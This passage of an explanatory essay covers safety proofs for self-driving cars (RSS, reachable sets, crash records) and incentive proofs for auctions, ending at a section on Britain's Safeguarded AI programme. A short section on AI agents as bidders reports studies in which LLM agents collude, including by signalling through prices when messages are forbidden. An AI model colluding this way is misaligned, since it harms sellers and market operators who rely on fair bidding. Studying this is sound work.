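A self-driving car shares the road with people whom its designers can't train or supervise and who often break the few rules they have. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a method for safety proofs despite this, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS assumes limits on what other drivers might do, as the light-curtain standard does for hands, instead of predicting what they will do. It then specifies how the car must drive to be safe within those limits.

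### The safe following distance

Suppose an automated car follows another car along a single lane. The driver in front may brake at any moment, but no harder than b_max. The automated car takes a time t to respond, and until then it may even be accelerating, at a rate of up to a. After that it brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. If v_r is the speed of the rear car and v_f the speed of the front car, the smallest safe distance between them is

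d = v_r t + a t²/2 + (v_r + a t)²/(2 b_min) − v_f²/(2 b_max)

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds. By then its speed may have risen to v_r + a t, and the third term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed. The last term is the distance the front car covers before it stops, which is shortest when it brakes at b_max.

Comparing where the cars stop is enough. The proof assumes b_max is larger than b_min, so once the rear car is faster, it stays faster and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end, and the formula leaves just enough room at the end.

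In an invented example, both cars drive at 20 meters per second (72 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 meters per second squared. The rear car covers 10.25 meters before it responds and 55.1 meters while braking. The front car can stop in 25 meters, so the safe distance is about 40.4 meters.

If the front car can actually brake at 10, it stops within 20 meters and the safe distance is about 45.4 meters. An automated car following at 40.4 meters could then hit it at 6.3 meters per second, or 23 km/h. Nothing in the proof would reveal this, because it takes b_max as given. The cars would still crash only if the automated car performed about as badly as the formula allows. If it brakes at 5 instead of 4, it stops with 6 meters to spare.

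Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction to cover a whole trip. Before two cars can collide, the gap between them must become unsafe. The rear car must then brake as the formula assumes until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Each unsafe period therefore ends without a collision, and the same argument applies to the next one. With several cars nearby, the automated car calculates its response to each one separately and follows the strictest. This works because the rules never require contradictory actions. If they also required drivers to speed up when someone approached fast from behind, a car could have to accelerate and brake at once.

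### Never causing a crash

The car can still be in a crash, because on a highway with cars on every side, it cannot stop one of them from driving into it. It could avoid such situations only by staying parked. The specification is therefore that the car never *causes* a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based it on the legal duty to take reasonable care, which they turned into rules such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly. When another driver breaks the rules, the automated car must still avoid the crash if it can do so without causing another. They also prove that there would be no collisions if everyone followed the rules and stayed within the limits.

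Most passengers want more than a guarantee that their car won't be to blame for a crash. If other people start driving worse, crashes could become more common even though the proof still holds. But the car's designers control only its own conduct, and Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, points out that the method breaks the vague goal of safety into conditions that someone can check.

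The proof also needs stronger assumptions about other drivers in some situations than in others. When the automated car is following another car, the proof assumes only that the driver in front won't reverse or brake too hard. But when two cars approach each other in the same lane, it assumes that the other driver will brake too, which is a much stronger assumption. With the numbers from the example, each car needs 65.4 meters to stop, so the safe distance is about 131 meters. If the other driver is asleep, the automated car can stop in time and still get hit.

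In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to check the rules for driving along a lane, but not those for moving sideways. In their model, both cars may choose any acceleration within the limits while the gap is safe, so the proof covers every such choice. They then derived specific controllers to which the proof also applies, and monitors that check during a drive whether the cars' motion still fits the model. Such a monitor could detect a front car braking at 10, but only after the braking had started, when the gap would already be too short.

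### Who chooses the limits

A very high b_max would make the assumption almost impossible to break. If it were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, and the safe distance in the example would rise to 65.4 meters. Other drivers would move into a gap that large, and the car would have to drop back each time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose reasonable values, because those values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

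In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard for such assumptions. For a set of traffic situations, it lists the minimum that a safety model must assume about the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the phrase with the question of whether a car should expect people to jump sideways into the road at any moment. The working group responsible for the standard says it doesn't cover errors in perception or prediction and doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group added a guide to choosing and validating the numbers in 2024 and has since completed an amendment. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical limits on the motion of other road users.

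Some researchers choose the numbers less formally. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) set b_min to 6 for a study of German highways, so that the RSS distance would roughly match a German rule of thumb to leave half as many meters as the speedometer shows in km/h. At 100 km/h the rule gives 50 meters, and the study's values give about 48. For the two cars in the example, the study's values give 32 meters, 8 less than the invented values. The same theorem applies to both sets of values, so it can't be used to decide which distance is right.

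### Reachable sets

The RSS formulas are specific to certain situations, such as following another car. A more general method calculates a *reachable set*, which contains every position another road user could occupy at a given future time, within assumed limits on that road user's behavior. Matthias Althoff and colleagues developed this approach for traffic in papers from 2011 onward. The car plans a path that stays out of all the reachable sets and repeats the check as it drives.

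Suppose a pedestrian stands 4 meters from the car's lane and moves at no more than 2 meters per second (these numbers are invented). The pedestrian can't reach the lane in less than two seconds. A car 5 meters long, driving at 10 meters per second with its front 12 meters away, needs 1.7 seconds to get past, so it may continue. If the assumed limit is 4 meters per second, to allow for running, the pedestrian could reach the lane in one second, and the car has to brake.

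The calculation has to finish before the car's next control decision, which leaves 10 to 100 milliseconds, according to *Online monitoring for safe pedestrian-vehicle interactions* (2019). That paper reports that earlier researchers showed such checks were feasible for lane changes on a real Cadillac. *SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check driving decisions made by a language model. It also predicts the most likely paths of nearby vehicles to capture how they interact, but relies on the sets for safety. The sets cover what other traffic can legally do, so they may not include a driver who runs a red light.

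### The cost of caution

Reachable sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who stands one meter from the lane and might run at 4 meters per second could enter it in a quarter of a second, but a 5-meter car at 10 meters per second takes half a second to travel its own length. No proof could show that the lane would stay clear while the car passed. Most city streets have people standing that close. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) describes a pedestrian on a crossing whose reachable set is so large that neither of two approaching cars may proceed. It instead calculates smaller sets from recordings of pedestrians who behaved similarly. The guarantee then holds only if the recordings cover what this pedestrian might do.

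Roboticists call the extreme case the *freezing robot problem*. In a dense crowd, the robot classifies every path forward as unsafe and stops, even though people in the same crowd get through. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues that milder forms occur in lighter traffic, such as an automated car creeping across an intersection.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that the robot freezes because it assumes that people will walk on as if it weren't there, and that uncertain predictions have little to do with the problem. In fact, people in crowds make room for each other. To test this, Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, sent a robot 6 meters across a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Diners barely noticed the first version, so the researchers gave it a body about the size of a human torso, a head and a sun hat.

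In 488 runs, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as one that expected people to step aside. The cooperative planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control, even with nearly one person per square meter. An operator stayed within a few meters of the robot in case of emergency and probably influenced the crowd.

This result is awkward for worst-case proofs because the robot gets through the crowd by relying on a prediction that people will cooperate. Trautman and colleagues admit that the prediction is presumably not quite right. A worst-case model can't assume this cooperation, because it has to allow for even one diner who doesn't cooperate because he is looking at his phone.

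### Trusting a prediction while it fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) offer a compromise in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*. Their robot predicts where a person will walk and tracks how accurate its predictions have been. When the person does something unexpected, the predictions spread over a wider area and the robot keeps a greater distance.

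The robot's model gives each action a person might take a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q measures how well the action serves the person's presumed goal. When β is large, the person almost always takes the best action, and when β is close to zero, all actions are about equally likely. Economists and psychologists usually treat β as a measure of how rational someone is, but Fisac and colleagues use it to measure the robot's confidence in its own model. A person who walks around a puddle the robot can't detect is acting rationally, but the model predicts their path poorly because it doesn't include the puddle.

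Suppose a person can walk straight ahead (Q = 0) or turn aside (Q = −1), and the robot assigns a 99% probability to β being 10 and 1% to it being 0.05 (the numbers are invented). If β is 10, the chance of turning aside is about 1 in 22,000. If β is 0.05, it is 49%. If the person turns aside even once, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that β is 10 from 99% to less than 1%.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying among them. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive drone usually kept a safe distance. It didn't come as close to them as drones whose confidence was fixed at a high or low value, and it reached its destination sooner. When people headed for a destination the drone didn't know, the adaptive drone was no safer than the others but several seconds faster.

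The people in the recordings could not react to the drone, so the test left out the cooperation that mattered in the cafeteria. The guarantee is also weaker than it seems, because the drone rejects any path with more than a 1% risk of collision but estimates that risk only from the path's most dangerous moment. If a path had five independent moments with a risk of 0.9% each, the total risk would be 4.4%, and the drone would still accept it. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic, and rely on the drone to replan as it makes new observations.

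*Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) combines the idea with reachable sets and applies it to a human-driven car. While the driver behaves as predicted, the set contains only the moves that the prediction allows, and it grows when confidence in the prediction falls. This works for drivers who behave unusually before they become dangerous. If a driver is predictable for ten minutes and then swerves, the set is smallest when the swerve begins. A faster update leaves more time to react, which is one reason for the special hardware in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026).

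### How people drive near automated cars

Many drivers don't keep the distances that safety models require. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found that drivers in a German data set were too close to the car in front about 8% of the time, and that about one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that just over half of drivers in data recorded by Waymo's cars in the United States strictly kept a safe distance, and most of the others fell only slightly short. These figures don't show how often drivers brake harder than b_max, because they measure only distance.

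The RSS proof still holds when a tailgater hits an automated car, because the driver behind is responsible for the gap. But Goodall (2021) reports that in 73% of California crashes in autonomous mode, another vehicle struck the automated car from behind.

People may also behave differently because a car is automated. In a survey of 998 drivers in China and South Korea, participants expressed a greater intention to bully automated cars than human drivers. Intentions are weak evidence of behavior, but some experiments support the finding. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022), 36 people crossing virtual streets jaywalked more often in front of automated cars. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* found that aggressive drivers were more likely to take advantage of an automated car than of a human driver, while moderate and defensive drivers were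 not.

Evidence from real roads is mixed. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, compared 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of nearby human drivers. The median gap was 7.6 meters for Waymo cars and 9.6 meters for human drivers, and the difference remained among cars at similar speeds. But gaps under 5 meters were rarer in front of Waymo cars, at 9% of cases compared with 14%. Drivers may be exploiting the Waymo car's caution, or they may have correctly judged that it will brake smoothly.

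Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026), in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, isolated the effect of knowing that a car is automated. In 2019 they drove a Cadillac on Maryland highways, sometimes with signs that said it was self-driving. About 30% of passing drivers stared at it for more than two seconds with the signs, compared with 3% without them. But there was no statistically significant difference in how often drivers behind it tailgated (12% with the signs, 11% without) or how often drivers who moved in front of it cut in closely (13% with, 12% without).

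The two results are compatible. Most of the Maryland drivers had probably never encountered a self-driving car, and a sign can't teach them how one drives. Jenness and colleagues warn that people may adapt as the cars become familiar. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports that field studies mostly find that people follow automated cars more closely than other cars, though some researchers attribute this to trust in the technology and some doubt that automation is the cause. Alhuraish and colleagues also cite Millard-Ball's game-theoretic argument that if automated cars always yield, other people do best to take every gap. This is a claim about incentives, like those that auction designers use in their proofs.

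If drivers cut in twice as often, every RSS theorem remains true, but the automated car is more often left without a safe gap. With the values from the example, two cars at 50 km/h need about 23 meters between them, three times the median gap in front of the Waymo cars. The required distance is smaller if the front car is faster. When a cut-in leaves too small a gap, the automated car has to brake to restore a safe one, and a crash before then would be the other driver's fault under the rules.

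### Crash records

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 58 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over the same distance in the same areas, while its own cars had 3. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than it estimates human drivers would have had. The table shows some of these crashes by type, regardless of who was at fault.

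| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The company compiled these figures itself, and the expected numbers depend on an adjustment for crashes that people don't report to the police. But *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the US insurance institute IIHS, also gives a 68% lower crash rate, based on about 50 million driverless miles. Rear-end crashes fell least and make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes. This fits Goodall's earlier finding, since even a car that drives carefully can do little to stop the driver behind from hitting it.

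Waymo treats the crash record as a check after the fact, and says it decides whether its cars are ready using a *safety case*, a structured argument that draws on many methods. The record's one great advantage over a proof is that it needs no model of other drivers, because it already includes the crashes that resulted when real people cut in, tailgated and ran red lights.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued in 2017 that such statistics could never be enough. They wanted at most one death per billion hours of driving, which they estimated was a thousand times fewer than with human drivers. Confirming that would take about 30 billion miles, and Waymo has driven less than 1% of that distance. In principle, the count restarts whenever the software changes. However, Waymo's record is already strong evidence for the more modest claim that its cars injure fewer people than human drivers do.

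Testing in simulation doesn't solve the problem, because the Lucas critique applies to traffic too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can give the right accident rate for one version of the software but miss a crash caused by the next version, which might confuse human drivers by doing something strange once in a hundred million times.

Developers could also use driving on real roads to help test the limits in a proof, by recording the hardest braking by any car in front. One driver who brakes at 10 meters per second squared would refute a limit of 8. The violation would probably not appear in the crash record, because an automated car is rarely following at exactly the minimum distance when someone brakes that hard.

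## Auctions: proofs from incentives

The designers of a self-driving car have to accept other drivers as they are, but an auction's designer writes the rules that determine what each bidder gains from each choice. If the rules make one choice best for everyone, the designer may be able to prove what will happen without predicting anyone's character or beliefs. Economists call this *mechanism design*. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes how they have used it since the 1990s to sell radio spectrum, match medical graduates to hospitals and assign students to schools.

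### Why honest bids pay

In a *second-price auction*, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Stamp dealers used the method as early as 1893, and the economist William Vickrey reinvented it in 1961. He argued that bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid would serve the bidder better, whatever the others do.

*An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (Kerber, Lange and Rowat, 2016) divides the proof into four cases. Let v be the item's value to a bidder, and m the highest bid from anyone else.

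Suppose first that a bid of v wins. Then m is at most v, and the bidder's profit is v − m, which is zero or more. Any other winning bid gives the same profit, because the price is still m, and a losing bid gives zero.

Suppose that a bid of v loses. Then m is at least v, and the profit is zero. Any other losing bid also gives zero profit. With a bid high enough to win, the bidder pays m, so the profit v − m is zero or negative.

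For a bidder who values the item at 100, the four cases look like this:

| Highest other bid | Bidding 100 | Another bid with the same result | A bid that changes the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Wins, profit 20 | 90 wins, profit 20 | 70 loses, profit 0 |
| 120 | Loses, profit 0 | 110 loses, profit 0 | 130 wins, loss 20 |

The bidder doesn't need to know how many rivals there are, what they want or whether they are rational. If everyone bids truthfully, the item goes to the person who values it most. The proof assumes that bidders know what the item is worth to them and care only about their own profit in this one auction.

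### Proofs that computers have checked

Kerber and colleagues wrote out the four cases for Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof. Their main file has 185 lines. They also describe how Tadjouddine, Guerin and Vasconcelos proved the same theorem with a model checker. Model checkers normally can't handle infinitely many possible bids, so Tadjouddine and colleagues recorded only whether a bid is above, equal to or below the bidder's value. They proved by hand that this simplification was sound, and the model checker then covered any number of bidders in a quarter of a second.

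In *Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code*, Caminati, Kerber and colleagues (2013) studied Vickrey auctions in which people can bid on combinations of goods. Each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because the winner took part. They proved that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one result, that the auction never gives the same good to two people, and that no bidder's payment is negative. Isabelle can generate working software from their definitions. In 2013 they had not finished proving that the algorithm matches the textbook definition of the auction, but Kerber and colleagues report finishing by 2015. The proofs do not cover the code that connects the auction to its users.

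*EconCSLib* (2026) used AI assistance to build a library of economic theorems for Lean, another proof checker. One file covers an auction of many goods in which a fast approximate rule picks the winners. It includes a checked proof that bidders who each want one particular bundle should bid truthfully.

These theorems are about profits. Isabelle can verify that a truthful bid earns at least as much as any other, but not that anyone will bid truthfully. Caminati and colleagues knew of no well-known errors in the hand-written theorems of auction theory. They write that the most prominent failures often come from the economic environment, for example when competitors threaten each other or openly seek to collude, and that their tools can't prevent this.

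### What a guarantee assumes about the other players

Dominant strategies are one of three common grounds for a guarantee in game theory. A *minimax* guarantee needs a weaker assumption, because it holds even if the other player is trying to do as much damage as possible. In the game of matching pennies, Anna and Ben each show one side of a coin. Anna wins a dollar from Ben if the sides match and pays him a dollar if they don't. If Anna tosses a fair coin and Ben can't see the result before he chooses, the sides match half the time whatever he does, so her expected payoff is zero.

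This guarantee is modest. If Ben always shows heads, Anna could win a dollar every round, but flipping the coin still earns her nothing on average. The guarantee also doesn't protect her from bad luck, and over 100 rounds she has about a 3% chance of losing 20 dollars or more.

A designer can use a dominant strategy to predict what players will do only if they are self-interested and understand where their interest lies. A minimax guarantee doesn't require these assumptions, but it also doesn't predict the players' behavior.

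The strongest of these assumptions is that players are in *equilibrium*, where each one's strategy is the best reply to what the others actually do. This requires their expectations of one another to be correct. In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays their own bid, so bidding the item's full value to them never makes a profit, and bidders have to guess how far below it to bid. Suppose two bidders each have a value equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, both bid half their value. Someone with a value of 80 bids 40, wins 80% of the time and makes an expected profit of 32. But if the rival always bids 45, a bid of 40 never wins, while a bid of 46 would make a profit of 34 every time.

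### The price of anarchy

A game can have several equilibria, some of which may be bad for the group. The *price of anarchy* is the best possible total benefit divided by the total benefit in the worst equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) credits Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou with introducing the concept. An upper bound on the price of anarchy applies to every equilibrium, so a verifier can use it without finding any of them.

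A short argument shows that an equilibrium of a first-price auction achieves at least half of the possible benefit. Suppose everyone knows everyone's value, and the highest is 100. The bidder with that value could bid 50, and would either win and earn a profit of 50 or lose to a rival who bid at least 50. Either way, the bidder's profit and the highest rival bid would add up to at least 50. In equilibrium, the bidder expects to earn at least as much as by bidding 50, and the seller receives at least the highest rival bid. Together they get at least 50 on average, which is half of the most that anyone could get out of the item.

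More elaborate versions of the argument give better limits. Syrgkanis and Tardos proved that equilibria achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the possible benefit, even when bidders compete for several items in separate first-price auctions. *An Improved Welfare Guarantee for First Price Auctions* (Hoy, Taggart and Wang, 2018) raised this to 74.3% for a single item and independent values, though the worst example known at the time achieved 86.9%. Researchers have since worked out the exact worst case. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) explains when such a limit also applies to bidders who know only the probabilities of their rivals' values.

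The total counts a dollar for the seller the same as a dollar for the buyer, so a low price of anarchy doesn't protect either of them. The limit also depends on what the bidders want. If they maximize profit and bid truthfully, a second-price auction loses none of the benefit. But many bids now come from programs that have to stay within a budget or reach a target. For these bidders, *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives the second-price auction a price of anarchy of 2, which means it loses half of the benefit in the worst case.

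### Rational players who cannot predict each other

Economists often defend the assumption of equilibrium by saying that players learn what to expect from one another. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young 2001) shows that even perfectly rational players can fail to learn this. In the paper's version of matching pennies, the players win treats such as ice cream and milk shakes instead of money, and neither knows exactly how much the other likes each one.

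Suppose Anna expects Ben to show tails. She wants to match, so she shows tails for certain. If Ben, who wants to mismatch, predicts this, he shows heads, and her prediction was wrong. Both can predict well only if at least one of them chooses at random. But rational players choose at random only when they like both options exactly equally. If Ben thinks Anna will show heads with probability 0.127, his tastes would have to make him like both options equally at exactly that probability. He can have reached only a finite number of predictions by any given day, while his tastes could lie anywhere in a continuous range, so the chance that he likes both options exactly equally is zero.

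This argument works for players who care only about the current game. Foster and Young extend it to players who think ahead, whatever method they use to learn from past play. They consider two-player games in which one player's gain is roughly the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to choose at random among all their options. If the players are slightly uncertain about each other's payoffs, almost certainly at least one of them never learns to predict the other. The predicted probabilities stay substantially wrong for some fraction of the time, however long they play.

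Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, finds a related problem when players know each other's payoffs. Suppose each player initially thinks the opponent might use any strategy up to a certain complexity, and can learn to predict any of them. To exploit this ability, a player needs a strategy more complex than that limit, which the opponent never considered. Nachbar proves that, in many repeated games, players who optimize will choose strategies that their opponents were certain they wouldn't use.

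Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players need to learn to predict only optimal play, not every strategy within the limit. Players can then learn an equilibrium in a class of games that includes coordination games, where people gain by doing the same thing, such as driving on the same side of the road.

A verifier has some options despite the impossibility results. Foster and Young point out that an outside observer may find stable averages even when the players can't predict each other. Anna's coin still guarantees her an average of zero. But a verifier who assumes that competitors have learned to anticipate each other needs a reason to think they can in that particular game.

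### How often people play the dominant strategy

People with a dominant strategy don't need to predict one another's behavior, but they have to recognize that strategy. Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what an item is worth to a bidder, so they can't tell whether a bid is truthful. Li describes a 1987 experiment in which Kagel and colleagues solved this problem by auctioning imaginary prizes and telling each participant how much cash they would receive for winning one. Participants played 30 rounds of either a second-price auction or an *ascending auction*, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. In theory the two are equivalent, since choosing the price at which to quit is like choosing a bid.

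If everyone followed the dominant strategy, the price would always equal the second-highest value. It did so in 76% of the ascending auctions, but in no more than 20% of the second-price auctions. Later experiments have found the same difference.

Bidders in second-price auctions usually bid too much. *Efficiency in Second-Price Auctions* re-examines data that Kagel and Levin published in 1993 and finds that experience did not make overbidding less frequent. The auctions still became more efficient, which the paper attributes to people overbidding by more similar amounts. Suppose two people value an item at 100 and 80, and both bid 30 too much. The person who values it at 100 still wins, but pays the other person's bid of 110.

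People make similar mistakes when much more is at stake. The US clearinghouse that assigns medical graduates to their first jobs asks them to rank the jobs and advises them to do so honestly. In simulations that Li cites, an applicant could gain by misreporting in only about one case in 10,000. Yet 17% of applicants in a survey said their list was not truthful. In an experiment that used the same algorithm and paid money, 23% of recent applicants submitted untruthful lists. Some untruthful lists may do no harm, such as one that leaves out a job the applicant would never get. But in Israel and Hungary, some students ranked a degree program without a scholarship above the same program with one, although the scholarship was worth thousands of euros.

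Distrust may be part of the reason, and it is sometimes justified. The medical clearinghouse once told applicants that honesty was their best policy, even though its older algorithm sometimes rewarded dishonesty. Google made the same false claim about its early advertising auctions. Li believes both claims were genuine errors.

### Rules with an obvious best choice

Li attributes the difference between the two auctions to one requiring people to think through hypothetical cases. In 2017 he proposed a stricter standard. A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at the first point where a player could depart from it, the worst possible result of continuing is at least as good as the best possible result of departing. Rules are *obviously strategy-proof* if telling the truth is obviously dominant for everyone.

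Suppose an item is worth 100 to a bidder in an ascending auction, and the price has reached 70. Quitting gives a profit of zero. Staying until 100 gives at worst zero, so the bidder can stay without considering the other bidders. Above 100, the bidder should quit because staying gives at best zero and may lead to a loss.

In a second-price auction, a truthful bid of 100 might lose and earn nothing, while a bid of 110 might win at a low price. The truthful bid would have won at the same low price, but bidders have to compare the two bids case by case to see that, and many apparently don't.

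Li's theory may not be the whole explanation. He cites an experiment in which Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch presented a sealed-bid second-price auction in a way that made its resemblance to an ascending auction clear. Bidders became more truthful, even though the best choice was still not obvious by Li's definition.

In a spectrum auction completed in 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission used obviously strategy-proof rules to buy back broadcasting rights from television stations. It made each station an offer and kept lowering it, and the station could quit at any time and stay on the air. Software had to check whether the remaining stations would fit on the available channels without interference, a problem with up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million constraints. Most owners couldn't have checked that software, but they didn't need to, because an owner with one station only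 had to quit when the offer fell below what the station was worth to them. An owner with several stations, however, might raise the price of the others by withdrawing one.

The auctioneer may also cheat. In a second-price auction with bids of 100 and 80, the auctioneer could invent a bid of 99 and charge the winner 99. In *Credible Mechanisms*, Akbarpour and Li (2018) study auctions in which the auctioneer has no incentive to cheat in ways that no single bidder would notice. They prove that, among auctions in which only winners pay and bidders' values are independent, only the ascending auction has this property and also makes truthful bidding a dominant strategy.

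### When the seller gets nothing

Suppose two bidders value an item at 100 and 80. In a second-price auction, the seller should get 80, leaving the winner a profit of 20. But if the first bidder pays the second 10 to bid zero, the seller gets nothing, the first bidder makes 90 after the bribe, and the second makes 10.

Vickrey's theorem still holds, and it helps the bidders collude. The second bidder was going to lose anyway, so bidding zero costs them nothing and even a small bribe is worth taking. They can't profit by breaking the agreement, because the first bidder still bids 100 and they would have to pay that to win. In a first-price auction, the first bidder would want to bid almost nothing, and the second could cheat by bidding slightly more.

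The item still goes to the person who values it most, so the outcome satisfies a specification that mentions only efficiency. Rules that are obviously strategy-proof don't prevent the bribe either. Li proves that under such rules no group can deviate and make every member strictly better off, but his result covers only gains within the auction. The second bidder's only gain from quitting early is the bribe, which is paid outside it.

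The seller can get nothing even when bidders don't collude. In an example from Caminati and colleagues, one bidder offers 2 for a pair of goods, and two others each offer 2 for either one of them. The two others win one good each. If either winner were absent, the remaining bidders could still get a total value of only 2, the same as they get now. Both winners therefore pay zero, even though the first bidder was willing to pay 2 for the pair. The auction has every property that the team proved with Isabelle.

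A seller can limit the damage from collusion with a *reserve price*, below which the item isn't for sale. If the reserve is 50 and at least one bidder is willing to pay more than that, the seller gets at least 50 whether or not the bidders collude. But if nobody values the item at 50 or more, it goes unsold.

### New Zealand's cheap spectrum

New Zealand began selling rights to radio spectrum in 1989 using sealed second-price bids. In one sale, recorded in Radio Spectrum Management's *Radio Frequency Tender 2*, BellSouth paid NZ$25.2 million for a nationwide mobile phone band. The phone company Telecom paid NZ$5,000 for the adjacent band, which was almost the same width. The government offered that band again in 1993 after court action.

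The winner paid the second-highest bid, so a band that attracted little competition could sell for almost nothing. Selling similar bands separately made this more likely. Vickrey's theorem covers a single item, but a company that needs one of two similar bands has no dominant strategy when the government sells them in separate auctions. If either band is worth 100 to the company and a second one is worth nothing, a company that bids 100 on both could win both at 80 each and lose 60. It has to guess which band will attract fewer rivals.

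The public could also see how much less the government received than the winner had offered. The New Zealand Gazette's *Radio Frequency Tendering* (1990) lists all the bids for one lot in another sale. The highest was $307,700 and the next was $45,000, so the winner had offered nearly seven times the price it would have to pay. New Zealand held its first conventional spectrum auction in 1996, according to Radio Spectrum Management's *About spectrum auctions*.

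These prices don't prove that second-price rules raise less money in general. Crandall (1998), in *New Zealand Spectrum Policy*, found that prices in New Zealand's cellular sales were very similar to those in American ascending auctions after adjusting for population. But Vickrey's theorem shows only that truthful bids are best for the bidders. It doesn't guarantee the seller a minimum price, so a government that specifies a minimum revenue for each band can't rely on it to meet that requirement.

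Other rules can have worse effects. Caminati and colleagues mention a seller who sets the reserve price for a second license at whatever the first one sold for. A company can then keep its competitors out of the market by bidding so much for the first license that only a monopolist could afford the second.

### Side deals in digital protocols

Strangers with money at stake also run many digital protocols. On a blockchain, users pay fees to have their transactions recorded, and a *block producer* chooses which transactions go into the next block. Conventional verification can show that the software follows its rules, while game-theoretic verification checks whether the participants gain by following them. The result depends on which moves the model allows.

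*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* describes the standard that Tim Roughgarden set for fee rules. Users must have no reason to misstate what they would pay, and block producers must have no reason to deviate from the rule. Users and producers must also have nothing to gain from deals outside the protocol, which Vickrey's theorem does not cover. Roughgarden showed that EIP-1559 meets this standard except when demand rises sharply.

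EIP-1559 charges each transaction a base fee and destroys the money, so the block producer can't secretly agree to refund part of it to a user. When demand jumps, the base fee is temporarily too low, and users compete by offering the producer extra payments. They then have to guess what others will offer, as in a first-price auction. To use the theorem in a safety proof, a verifier would have to exclude such jumps or find a separate guarantee for them.

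### AI agents as bidders

An AI agent could in principle follow a dominant strategy more reliably than a person, because its developer can instruct it to. But language models learn from human text and may share human difficulties. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that auction formats rank in the same order for language models as for people.

*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tests language models in groups of three in second-price and ascending auctions. It varies the prompts, for example by suggesting ways to reason about the cases or by stating the best strategy. The paper concludes that simple interfaces steer the models' behavior. If this holds for other models, designers can apply what they have learned from people, but they can't assume an agent maximizes perfectly just because it is software.

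A different problem is that competent agents may learn to collude. In *tacit collusion*, competitors keep prices favorable to themselves without an explicit agreement. Suppose two agents compete every day for an identical item worth 100 to each of them. If both bid truthfully, the price is 100 and neither makes a profit. If they take turns, with one bidding 100 and the other zero, each gets a free item every second day and makes an average profit of 50 a day. An agent that bids out of turn gains nothing, because it would have to pay 100 to win. The agents need no messages, bribes or threats, and two learning programs could learn this pattern by trial and error.

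*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) tested language models in a market where both buyers and sellers name prices. When a buyer offers at least what a seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. Most of the agents ran on GPT-4.1. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could write to each other. Mixing models from different companies did not always reduce collusion, so using agents from several developers is not a dependable safeguard.

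A market operator could forbid messages between sellers, but agents can also signal through their prices. Today's agents are far more capable than GPT-4.1 and may need less communication to coordinate. Setting a reserve price doesn't require knowing what the agents have learned. With a reserve of 50, the two agents that take turns would each still profit from winning, and the seller would receive 50 a day.

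## The Safeguarded AI programme: choosing what to model

Only a few human actions matter to a proof about an auction or a highway. A general-purpose AI system affects people in many more ways, so the researchers who proposed guaranteed safe AI had to decide how the system's world model should represent people. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme then had to choose which parts of the world to model first.

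### People in guaranteed safe AI

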